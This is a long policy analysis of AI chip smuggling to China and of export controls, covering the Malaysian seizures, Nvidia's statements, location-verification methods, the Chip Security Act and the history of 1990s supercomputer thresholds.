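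Malaysia has stopped some shipments before they left. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials link both seizures to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the syndicate's losses at over $25 million. That is less than 1% of the unexplained $3.2 billion in server trade between Malaysia and China over the previous two years, although the two figures cover different periods.

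The legal basis for these seizures is a 2025 Malaysian rule that requires a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Yet The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the permit rule leaves out some goods or sellers. Malaysia's trade minister has also asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian customers, which suggests his officials don't have a full list.

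### Nvidia's changing account

For most of this period Nvidia denied that much smuggling was taking place. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. A spokesman said the company's "rigorous" system tracked all sales of its processors, including second-hand ones. Huang also claimed that Nvidia's newest racks were too big to smuggle.

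In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters found a record of a GB300 NVL72, a rack that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, in loan documents from Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that the rack was at a data centre linked to a former executive of Megaspeed. Gigabyte, the server maker, traced the serial number to a customer in Malaysia that had received the rack legally in late 2025. Gigabyte said the customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations.

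Huang changed his account before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly diverted anything. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the chips went astray with "our customers' customers' customer".

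Some evidence supports him. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, after some inspections of its chips proved impossible, and says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any. A person familiar with the Justice Department's investigations told reporters that Nvidia isn't a target. It has also been a problem for at least thirty years that dealers know who their customers are and the manufacturer doesn't.

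Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's own inspections found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000. A complicated supply chain doesn't explain the gap, because Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia directly as well as through a server maker. The missing 50,000 may have been in storage or at other sites, but Nvidia had the figures to calculate the difference. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

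After Lui's arrest, Nvidia also called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically". Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that, according to Nvidia, diverted servers often don't last long without its support. Buyers evidently disagree, since they pay a premium and can hire independent repairers. The lenders in Shanghai evidently disagreed too, since one bank accepted the GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and a bank wouldn't normally accept hardware it expected to stop working soon.

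### Three readings of the leaks

The leaks can be read as evidence that chips are uncontrollable by nature. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* contrasts chipmaking machines with chips, which manufacturers make by the million and smugglers can easily conceal. This would explain why hundreds of thousands of chips apparently reached China and why dozens of dealers had modest stocks.

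The small size of chips explains the known cases less well. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents (89%) in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If those allegations are true, most of the chips moved through two very large customers, in servers and racks too large to carry in a suitcase. Large schemes are easier to detect, so their share of all smuggling is probably smaller, but chip size can't explain why they succeeded for so long.

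A more favourable reading is that the controls work imperfectly. Chinese buyers pay up to twice the normal price and do without Nvidia's support, and China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Goodman and colleagues counted expense and lost support as success in the 1990s. Chinese developers also badly want the restricted hardware. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training. However, the controls don't fully explain China's small share, because Beijing also restricts purchases of American chips. And if smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, the controls are stopping much less than their thresholds imply.

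Others blame the smuggling on thin enforcement. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, and proposes that the government certify distributors and require the use of approved shipping companies. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than twice what BIS then spent on export enforcement in a year. If enforcement was so limited, the smuggling is weak evidence of how well a serious effort could work.

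The first and third readings are closer than they seem, because how controllable something is depends on how much money and effort control takes. The hardware reading implies that more enforcement would stop few smuggled chips or wouldn't be worth the cost, while the enforcement reading implies that a moderate increase would stop many. Total quantities can't settle this, since both readings imply that they are large. The known cases favour the enforcement reading for shipments of thousands of chips, where a licence review or a proper audit had a good chance of revealing a problem. The hardware reading is more convincing for orders of a few hundred chips, a size that Chinese dealers told reporters was ordinary.

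### Data that could settle the dispute

The rule of 19 November 2026 provides a natural experiment on chip smuggling. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips. Nvidia has reportedly told its partners to pause shipments of AI servers to the first four. If smuggling depended on unlicensed sales in these countries, the premium on smuggled chips in China should rise over the next year and the quantity should fall. If dealers buy through other countries instead and prices hardly move, the case that chips are uncontrollable becomes much stronger. Blackwell models are the best chips to watch, because China can't buy them legally and a change in H200 licences would affect their price less.

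Researchers could use serial numbers to estimate how much smuggling investigators detect, instead of guessing. Suppose researchers collected the serial numbers of 1,000 restricted chips in use in China, and 250 belonged to shipments investigators already knew about. The known cases would cover about a quarter of the total. The sample would have to be fairly representative, which is difficult when owners have reasons to hide their chips. But the Shanghai rack shows that a manufacturer can trace a serial number to its first customer within days.

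It would also help to know what shares of racks, servers and single chips go missing after sale to the same countries. If racks disappear as often as single chips, the size of the hardware matters little and the failure probably lies in how companies and officials check buyers. Calculating these shares requires a record of every sale and resale, which no government has. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS require exporters and owners to report each export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Random inspections could then show how many chips were missing, including those in schemes that prosecutors had not discovered.

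## Can technical safeguards make hardware easier to control?

The number, price and size of machines mostly reflect what ordinary customers want, and governments usually have to accept them. But manufacturers can build in features that help a government find a machine or limit its use. For example, the ownership records that CNAS proposed would be much easier to keep up to date if each chip could confirm its location.

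### Hard and soft controls

In their 1994 paper, Goodman and colleagues distinguished "hard" controls, which try to prevent the misuse of a computer, from "soft" controls, which only detect it. The difference is like that between a locked door and a camera above the door.

The American safeguards plan for exported supercomputers imposed both hard and soft controls on machines rated at 195 MTOPS or more. The hard controls included limits on passwords, programs and networks, and a ban on access by citizens of restricted countries. The soft controls included logs, records of how each program ran, and checks for attempted break-ins.

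Goodman and colleagues wanted to relax the hard controls first and the soft ones later, as a Russian site earned trust. They reasoned that people can't show good faith if they are unable to misuse a machine, while logs can provide evidence of good behavior. They also suggested that computers could eventually send their logs by satellite to monitors abroad, which would be less intrusive than stationing Western staff at the site.

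A soft control works only if someone checks the results. By 1998 the Commerce Department had stopped reviewing computer logs, so the logs did little to deter anyone. A hard control works without anyone checking, but it also hinders harmless work. For example, a weather bureau that can run only approved programs has to ask permission to try a new forecasting method.

Hard controls can also limit how many processors work together. Goodman and colleagues described a possible transputer circuit board that would block links to chips on other boards. Chips on the same board could still share a task, but the owner couldn't join several boards into a larger computer.

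A draft American rule from early 2026 applied a similar idea to AI chips. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips* relays a Reuters report that even shipments of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a licence unless the manufacturer monitored their use and stopped the buyer from linking them. This addresses a weakness, since smugglers can combine many small purchases. But honest buyers of 500 chips usually want to link them too, so many would probably prefer to apply for the licence.

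### Tags and safeguards in the 1990s

In 1996 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied electronic tags for exported equipment. A tag would combine a satellite positioning receiver, encryption and a wireless link to report the equipment's location. It might also report how the equipment was used, such as whether a machine tool had made parts that resembled aircraft components. Early versions already monitored nuclear materials.

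The tags of the time suited only large objects, such as machine tools or helicopter engines. RAND also warned that every seller of a technology would have to use them, because buyers would otherwise choose untagged products. It thought tags could become important but should never be the only form of oversight.

American developers were working on safeguards for the computers themselves by 1994:

- a version of the Unix operating system that ran only approved programs;
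- a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that kept a permanent record of a workstation's activity;
- "meltdown" software, which stopped the computer from running unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times;
- programs that searched large collections of logs for the few events worth an investigator's time.

The log-searching programs showed the most promise, but none of the safeguards had proved to be cheap, sensitive enough to catch most illegal activity and hard to get around. Experts also doubted that manufacturers would adopt them widely. Meltdown software would have artificially restored dependence on the manufacturer, because even a workstation that needed no repairs for years would have needed the manufacturer's permission to keep running.

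### Registries of chips

To tell whether a chip is in the wrong place, an official has to know where it should be. Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry for this purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical controls, mentions a proposal to record serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter.

The United States doesn't yet have such a list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that licence applications and export filings show BIS the quantities shipped to each buyer over time, but not what is at each site now. Only data centres with a special approval, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs for BIS and report to it twice a year.

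A registry would help most with resale, because each new owner would have to add an entry. But if nobody checked the entries, it would go out of date for the same reason as the manufacturers' customer databases of the 1990s. Inspectors can also be fooled. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly sent the real servers to China, then showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A dummy would fail a check that requires a response only the real chip can produce.

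### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification checks where a chip is by timing its replies to "landmark" servers at known locations. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged this the most promising way to locate a chip. A landmark sends the chip a random number over the internet, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number stops the owner from preparing the reply in advance.

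The landmark then calculates how far away the chip could be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives ½ × 10 × 300 = 1,500 km. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond, which gives 1,000 km. The larger figure is the safer limit because radio links are faster than fibre. The chip is usually much closer than either figure, since cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay.

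Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, which is more than 1,800 km from the nearest part of the Chinese mainland or Hainan island. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, that chip can't be in either place. Ruling out China is harder for chips said to be in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, because a landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further, since the chip must be within the maximum distance set by each reply time.

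A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A 100-millisecond delay could come from a chip thousands of kilometres away, or from one in the next building whose owner held back the reply. The method can therefore show that a chip is close to a landmark, but not that it is far from one. An honest owner can pass only if a landmark is nearby, and a government has to treat a missing or slow reply as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling.

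The check also can't show who is using the chip, as Hoefer (2025) points out in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. A chip can't reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method reveals little before installation. In the largest smuggling cases, the servers were allegedly diverted at that stage.

### How well it works in tests

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to locate rented machines from signal delay alone. They first timed signals from a machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, to 30 servers around the world. The smallest circle that the delays placed it in had a radius of 3,168 km, which excluded New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

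The researchers got much better results by measuring in the other direction, from a public network of small measuring devices. For a machine with Nvidia's B200 chip, the round trip from the nearest device took 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 km away at the speed of signals in fibre. Combining the results from 168 devices placed it within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was. For a machine with an older chip, the V100, the nearest useful device was farther away, and they could place the machine only within 270 km of its stated site.

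Either result would usually be enough to identify the country. But the owners of these machines weren't trying to deceive anyone. One measuring device also had to be left out because it recorded a physically impossible time, probably due to an error in its registered location. A working system would need landmarks that a government can trust, and enough of them near data centres.

A location check would also need to confirm which chip had replied. Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its secret key, which would let another computer near the landmark answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny physical differences instead of a stored key. They re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. Alpay and Alpay also told two chips apart every time from their memory delays, but the chips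 were different models. Neither result shows that a fingerprint could pick out one chip from a million of the same model.

### Nvidia's software

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) described this kind of tracking as highly feasible but two to four years away. But in December 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia was already privately demonstrating an optional program that estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

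The program, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as open-source software that data centres install on their servers. It can read information about the chips but can't change anything, and it sends that information to a service that Nvidia runs. It supports three generations of chips, but only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can use it to prove their identity cryptographically. The evidence is therefore weaker for the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

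On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the program compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The data would let Nvidia confirm the identity and location of chips when BIS inspects a customer, and Nvidia says it will also continue physical inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't said how it will enforce the requirement or punish customers who ignore it, and that the program covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the total, since American customers alone seem to have received nearly two million H200s.

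Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it sells the chips, runs the servers and holds the data. In the Megaspeed case, it had the figures showing a gap of 50,000 processors. The program would be more convincing if BIS received the results directly or ran some of the landmarks itself.

### The Chip Security Act

In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, wanted a law directing regulators to require that chips report their location and not start up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven colleagues introduced in the House that May, kept the location check. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that the draft left out consumer hardware, avoided anything like a compulsory "kill switch", and put off more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a study.

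The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But Nvidia has since required some customers to use its own location software, which makes Foster's account easy to believe.

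The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last leading lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it hasn't yet voted on this one. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and a softer version of the MATCH Act, which would let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission.

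The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America lists inspections, signed statements from companies and location signals as possible methods. Signed statements would add little, since the Malaysian buyer of the rack that turned up in Shanghai had already signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations. Location signals from the chips would give officials information that doesn't depend on the buyer's word.

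### What a remote check changes

Remote checks hardly affect the number of chips a government has to watch, but they make each check very cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate from the team behind the IAPS report that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Spread over the 879,000 chips BIS approved for China, that is little more than $1 per chip. One physical visit a year to the sites that might hold those chips could cost up to $24 million.

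But the $1 million doesn't cover follow-up. If a government checked a million chips each month and one in a thousand failed to reply for an innocent reason, such as a repair or a broken connection, it would get 1,000 false alarms a month. BIS now completes about 150 end-use checks a month for all products. Staff could settle many of the alarms by telephone, or settle several with one visit to a site, but the number of investigators would still limit how many chips the government could effectively monitor.

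Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using cheap checks to decide where to make expensive ones. A missed reply could lead to a video tour of the data centre, and then to a visit if the tour left doubts. They also propose asking owners at short notice to return a few randomly chosen chips. This is hard to fake, but it takes working hardware away from honest customers.

Other safeguards include a registry, which makes resale easier to follow, and a block on linking chips, which makes them less scalable. A chip that needs a regular licence to start would depend on its maker for as long as it ran. Some researchers want to add a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case, which could enforce many different rules on an AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a strong enough version would make location checks unnecessary, because a government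 could rely on the chip's limits wherever it was. But the report also says that current protections on chips such as the H100 probably aren't secure enough for some of these rules, so manufacturers might have to design new chips.

### Objections to built-in controls

Critics' most serious objection concerns security. Hoefer argues that a feature that reports a chip's location gives attackers something to exploit and could reveal where sensitive computers are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that chips already send out a lot of data about their temperature and power use, so adding a location check would be a minor change. That reply is mostly right for a soft control. An attacker who breaks into a system that only receives signed replies may learn where the chips are, while one who breaks into a system that can switch chips off could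 disable thousands of data centres at once. The case for location checks is therefore much stronger than that for remote shutdown, and Congress was wise to keep the two separate.

Privacy depends on how much data the software collects. A delay check needs only a signature and a time, which reveal nothing about the customer's work. Nvidia's program collects more because data centres also use it to monitor the condition of their chips. A law could require only the data needed for the delay check and leave the rest optional.

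Foreign buyers may still dislike hardware that reports to an American company or government. RAND's 1996 warning applies here, since buyers who object could switch to an untracked product. But few companies make AI chips, and Chinese chips still lag behind, so most buyers outside China have no better alternative for now. Some may even welcome a cheap way to prove that they follow the rules. Hoefer expects honest companies to bear most of the burden while smugglers find ways around the system. That would be true if officials ignored missing replies, but if they follow up, smugglers have to explain why their chips stopped replying.

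China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, according to TRT World, and Nvidia denied it. Security specialists say that engineers can build location checks without exposing customers' data, but Beijing may not believe them, and it could use the issue to justify favouring domestic chips. American companies would then lose sales in China, but the control itself would be weakened less, because the checks matter most in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where smugglers buy chips that are legal to own.

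The trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds may provide some of the missing evidence, because it will show how often honest customers fail the check.

Safeguards are harder to add to chips that have already been sold. A software update can add them to some chips, as Nvidia's support for Hopper chips shows, but the owner has to install it, and someone who has smuggled a chip into China never will. A government could make the update a condition of future purchases, which would work on a cloud company that buys new chips every year but not on a front company that has already closed. No location check will cover the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably moved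 to China.

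## How long does a class of hardware stay controllable?

Registries and location checks can make a machine easier to control, but they don't stop ordinary computers from becoming as powerful. Between 1991 and 2002 the United States raised its main computer threshold nearly a thousandfold, equivalent to doubling it about every 13 months.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan controlled supercomputers by name, using a list of about ten of the fastest machines. Goodman and colleagues recount that by late 1990 new models were undermining this arrangement, and several European companies that weren't bound by it seemed ready to enter the market. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS.

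Workstation makers soon found that supercomputer rules applied to their machines. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations exceeded it. That September, a government report on promoting exports proposed raising it to 2,000 MTOPS. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Japan protested and would accept no more than 1,500.

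The table shows the supercomputer threshold for 1991 and 1994. From 1995 it shows the level above which civilian buyers in tier 3 countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | The list of named machines was out of date |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Workstations had passed the old limit, and the government wanted more exports |
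| October 1995 | 7,000 | Officials expected such machines to be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | New mass-market processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | A 26,000 MTOPS computer was about to go on general sale |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The president no longer thought MTOPS a meaningful standard |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Computers at this level were widely available |

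The 7,000 MTOPS threshold lasted almost four years, and then the government announced five increases in 30 months. The General Accounting Office's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) explains that, for the increases of 2000, officials asked manufacturers which mass-market processors they would produce in the next six months and treated those processors as uncontrollable. Manufacturers expected to make tens of thousands of chips and computers a month, so a model could pass 100,000 units within its first year.

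When President Clinton raised the threshold to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, he said he would prefer to end the controls altogether, but a 1998 law required them. President Bush next raised it to 190,000 MTOPS, the exact rating of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, according to a report cited by McLoughlin and Fergusson. The Federal Register notice (2002) gave the reason as "the widespread availability of computers".

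By fiscal 2004, American export controls on high-performance computers affected very few sales. According to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2005), the government approved eight licences for computers that year, worth $39.3 million, while all American computer exports came to about $40 billion. The department saw no particular difficulty in enforcing controls on the most advanced models, because a few companies made them in small quantities. It warned that enforcement could become difficult if computers improved faster than the threshold rose and the controls began to cover mass-market machines.

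### Why the government gave up MTOPS

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula overstated the performance of cheap computers. It counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips were by then designed to do quickly for sound and video. Counting these operations could double a machine's rating, though they made it no better at scientific work. The formula also understated the performance of vector computers, such as the Crays, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers.

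The new measure counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers and gives vector processors three times as much weight:

Adjusted Peak Performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The new threshold was 0.75 trillion operations per second, weighted by type of computer. A vector computer therefore needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other computer above 2.5 trillion. Officials chose the weights to roughly match how the two types performed on real tasks. They chose the threshold partly because Chinese institutions had built clusters from ordinary parts that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

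The change moved the controls towards machines that were still rare and made by few companies, but it didn't make the threshold last. By the bureau's figures, a chip that manufacturers expected to produce by the end of 2007 would rate 0.0384, so 20 of them would exceed the threshold.

A measure can also go out of date because the dangerous use changes. AI models mostly calculate with short numbers. Officials stopped counting such calculations in 2006 because they had little to do with weapons design, but total processing performance (TPP) counts them again.

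### The forecast of 1995

Goodman and colleagues had predicted that the lower bound of controllability would pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. In August 2000, manufacturers were about to sell a four-processor computer rated at about 24,000 MTOPS. The forecast was based on larger multiprocessor machines, which must have passed 16,000 MTOPS earlier. It was therefore correct, though it gave only a minimum.

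In a 1998 press release, reproduced in *HPC Report* (Young, 1998), the Commerce Department said the study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. This was an easy test to pass, because the study had expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997.

Officials also stopped using the study's assumption that a computer becomes uncontrollable two years after its introduction. Under that rule, a computer introduced in early 2001 would have stayed controllable until early 2003, but the government raised the threshold for it in August 2000. Part of the rapid increase therefore came from a change in how officials judged controllability. The change was reasonable for a model that sold tens of thousands of units a month, since nobody could have tracked it even in its first year, but less reasonable for a large server with a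 few hundred buyers.

Computers freed from control as the threshold rose still had military uses. GAO counted 172 Defense Department uses of computers rated up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on computers between 20,000 and 28,000. The August 2000 increase removed controls on machines suited to those 47 uses, although some of the work could probably have run on slower computers. The president's report to Congress discussed only 22 uses in all.

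The 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged controls still viable but "much weaker than in the past". The original study had already conjectured that most military uses would be possible on uncontrollable machines before the end of the decade.

### Joining ordinary machines

Clusters weakened the controls more than any single new computer did, because most clusters had no component that was easy to control. Most offices also left their workstations idle at night and on weekends, so an organisation could run them as a cluster at little extra cost.

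Goodman and colleagues cite studies in which clusters of up to about 16 workstations matched more tightly connected computers on many tasks. Clusters did well at ray tracing, which computes the path of light through a scene, because each part of the picture can be computed independently. They also handled some fluid-flow calculations. They did badly at weather prediction, modelling shallow water and solving certain large systems of equations that are hard to divide, because their processors had to wait for results from one another.

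By May 1999, people had built clusters from ordinary parts that were rated at about 70,000 MTOPS. At the time, a single computer for a civilian buyer in China needed a licence if it was rated above 7,000. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective, but a cluster could not necessarily replace a supercomputer with the same rating, because MTOPS does not measure the connections between machines. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Still, the skills were spreading to the places that worried officials most. An Indian institution on the Commerce Department's list of risky buyers was already advertising its own cluster design.

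McLoughlin and Fergusson describe an option to control the network instead of the computers, by restricting exports of switches, interface cards and fibre optics. Critics objected that these were cheap and available from other countries. Manufacturers thought governments could control only the best networks, which were proprietary and needed their maker's support. This is consistent with the rule that a collection of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable component. A government that can't control ordinary processors may still be able to control the equipment that links thousands of them into one system.

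Training an AI model at several sites raises the same communication problem. Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and train it on different data. They must periodically combine their changes. At two bytes per number, a full set of changes is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. If the sites exchange changes after every ten-second step, they spend more time waiting than calculating. If they exchange them after every hundred steps, they wait less than 2% of the time, but the copies diverge more between exchanges, so the developer may need more computing or end up with a worse model.

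A developer can therefore accept some loss of efficiency to use smaller sites. The working group whose views Tang and Tran report considered the possibility of splitting a job across about ten clusters of chips, but gave no example of a leading model trained that way. Detecting such a job would be difficult because cloud companies would have to compare accounts for signs of coordination, such as when each one was active, how it organised its work and who paid for it. They would inevitably collect data on many innocent researchers and small companies.

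Splitting a job across several sites makes the job harder to detect, but doesn't reduce the large number of AI chips that a restricted buyer has to obtain. Splitting jobs therefore weakens controls on large data centres more than controls on chip sales.

### Renting what one can't import

A company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one abroad. Renting is in some ways easier to control than a sale. The owner of the chips already measures each customer's use for billing and can cut off access within moments, which nobody can do with a server that has been sold and can't be located.

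But the owner has to know who the customer is. Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China have reached cloud services through intermediaries that hid their identities. They describe such services as the easiest route for buyers that can't import the chips.

American law has been slow to deal with remote access. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It doesn't explicitly mention remote access, as Senator Dave McCormick (2025) pointed out when he and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to amend the act. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't regard cloud computing services as exports. That is hard to reconcile with the bureau's later view that renting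 such computing power to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to require licences for remote access and to punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The House had passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The new version went to the Senate Banking Committee, as Latham & Watkins note. It had still not become law in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action published its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also supports the bill, but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

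BIS went ahead in November with its rule on foreign data centres. Tang and Tran's working group had thought this approach "quite doable", because the government can make limits on users a condition of exporting the chips. The group found data centres inside the United States harder to control, since a chip that never leaves the country needs no export licence. A new law would probably matter most for these domestic data centres.

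Closing one route also sends buyers to others. If renting becomes harder, Chinese companies have more reason to buy smuggled chips or to rent from providers beyond American reach. They have less need to rent if they can buy H200s legally. If remote access falls after November, officials should therefore check whether smuggling has risen before calling the rule a success.

### Chips made in China

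Computers made in restricted countries had little effect on the lower bound in the 1990s because they fell behind Western computers that could not be controlled. Chinese AI chips may have a larger effect, because withholding a foreign chip achieves little once Huawei or another Chinese company can supply an equally good one in the same quantity.

China doesn't yet make enough advanced AI chips to replace imports. American rules would let Chinese companies buy nearly one million H200s. According to an estimate cited by Tang and Tran, that is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026, which puts Chinese output below half a million. Huawei alone reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, so output has probably grown, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of chip.

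Besides having better software and connections, the H200 does more work than Huawei's Ascend chips for the same electricity. Tang and Tran note that the gap narrows when Chinese engineers tune the hardware and software to work together. A developer with plenty of power can also make up for inefficient chips by using more of them, if factories can make enough.

Beijing is trying to speed up the switch to Chinese chips. It has reportedly allowed some imports on condition that the buyer also purchases a minimum share of Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. Tang and Tran conclude that legal H200 sales are more likely to tide Chinese companies over until domestic production grows than to keep them dependent on American designs. If so, the sales will do little to extend American control. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment might do more, because they limit how many good chips Chinese factories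 can produce.

### Doing the same work with less

Goodman and colleagues found that better programs gradually reduce the computing power needed for a given problem. A task that needs controlled hardware today may run on ordinary machines a few years later, even if those machines don't improve.

Better methods add to the effect of faster chips. Suppose that an AI capability takes 50,000 H100s today, that better methods halve the computing it needs every year, and that chips double in speed every two years. These rates are invented. After four years, the same capability would need about 780 new chips, close to the 750 H100s at which the November rule now applies. Without faster chips, the number needed would take about six years to fall that far.

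A threshold can therefore delay a particular capability but not withhold it forever. The delay may end much sooner if someone publishes the finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

### The growth of the largest sites

Controls can stay useful for longer if users keep finding harder problems and have the money for computers that can handle them. Engineers who get a faster computer usually give it a harder problem. They add detail to a simulation or shorten the time between its steps, and some take on work that nobody could attempt before, so new uses keep appearing above the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues warned that these new uses depend on money as well as science. No customer had been willing to pay for the largest possible version of some parallel computers, such as the Cray T3D. If budgets had stopped growing, uncontrollable machines would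 eventually have caught up with the most demanding work.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Better methods also help the developers with the most chips, so a company with ten times as many chips as its rival may keep its lead while both improve. A limit on a country's total chip supply can preserve such a lead long after it has stopped blocking any particular capability.

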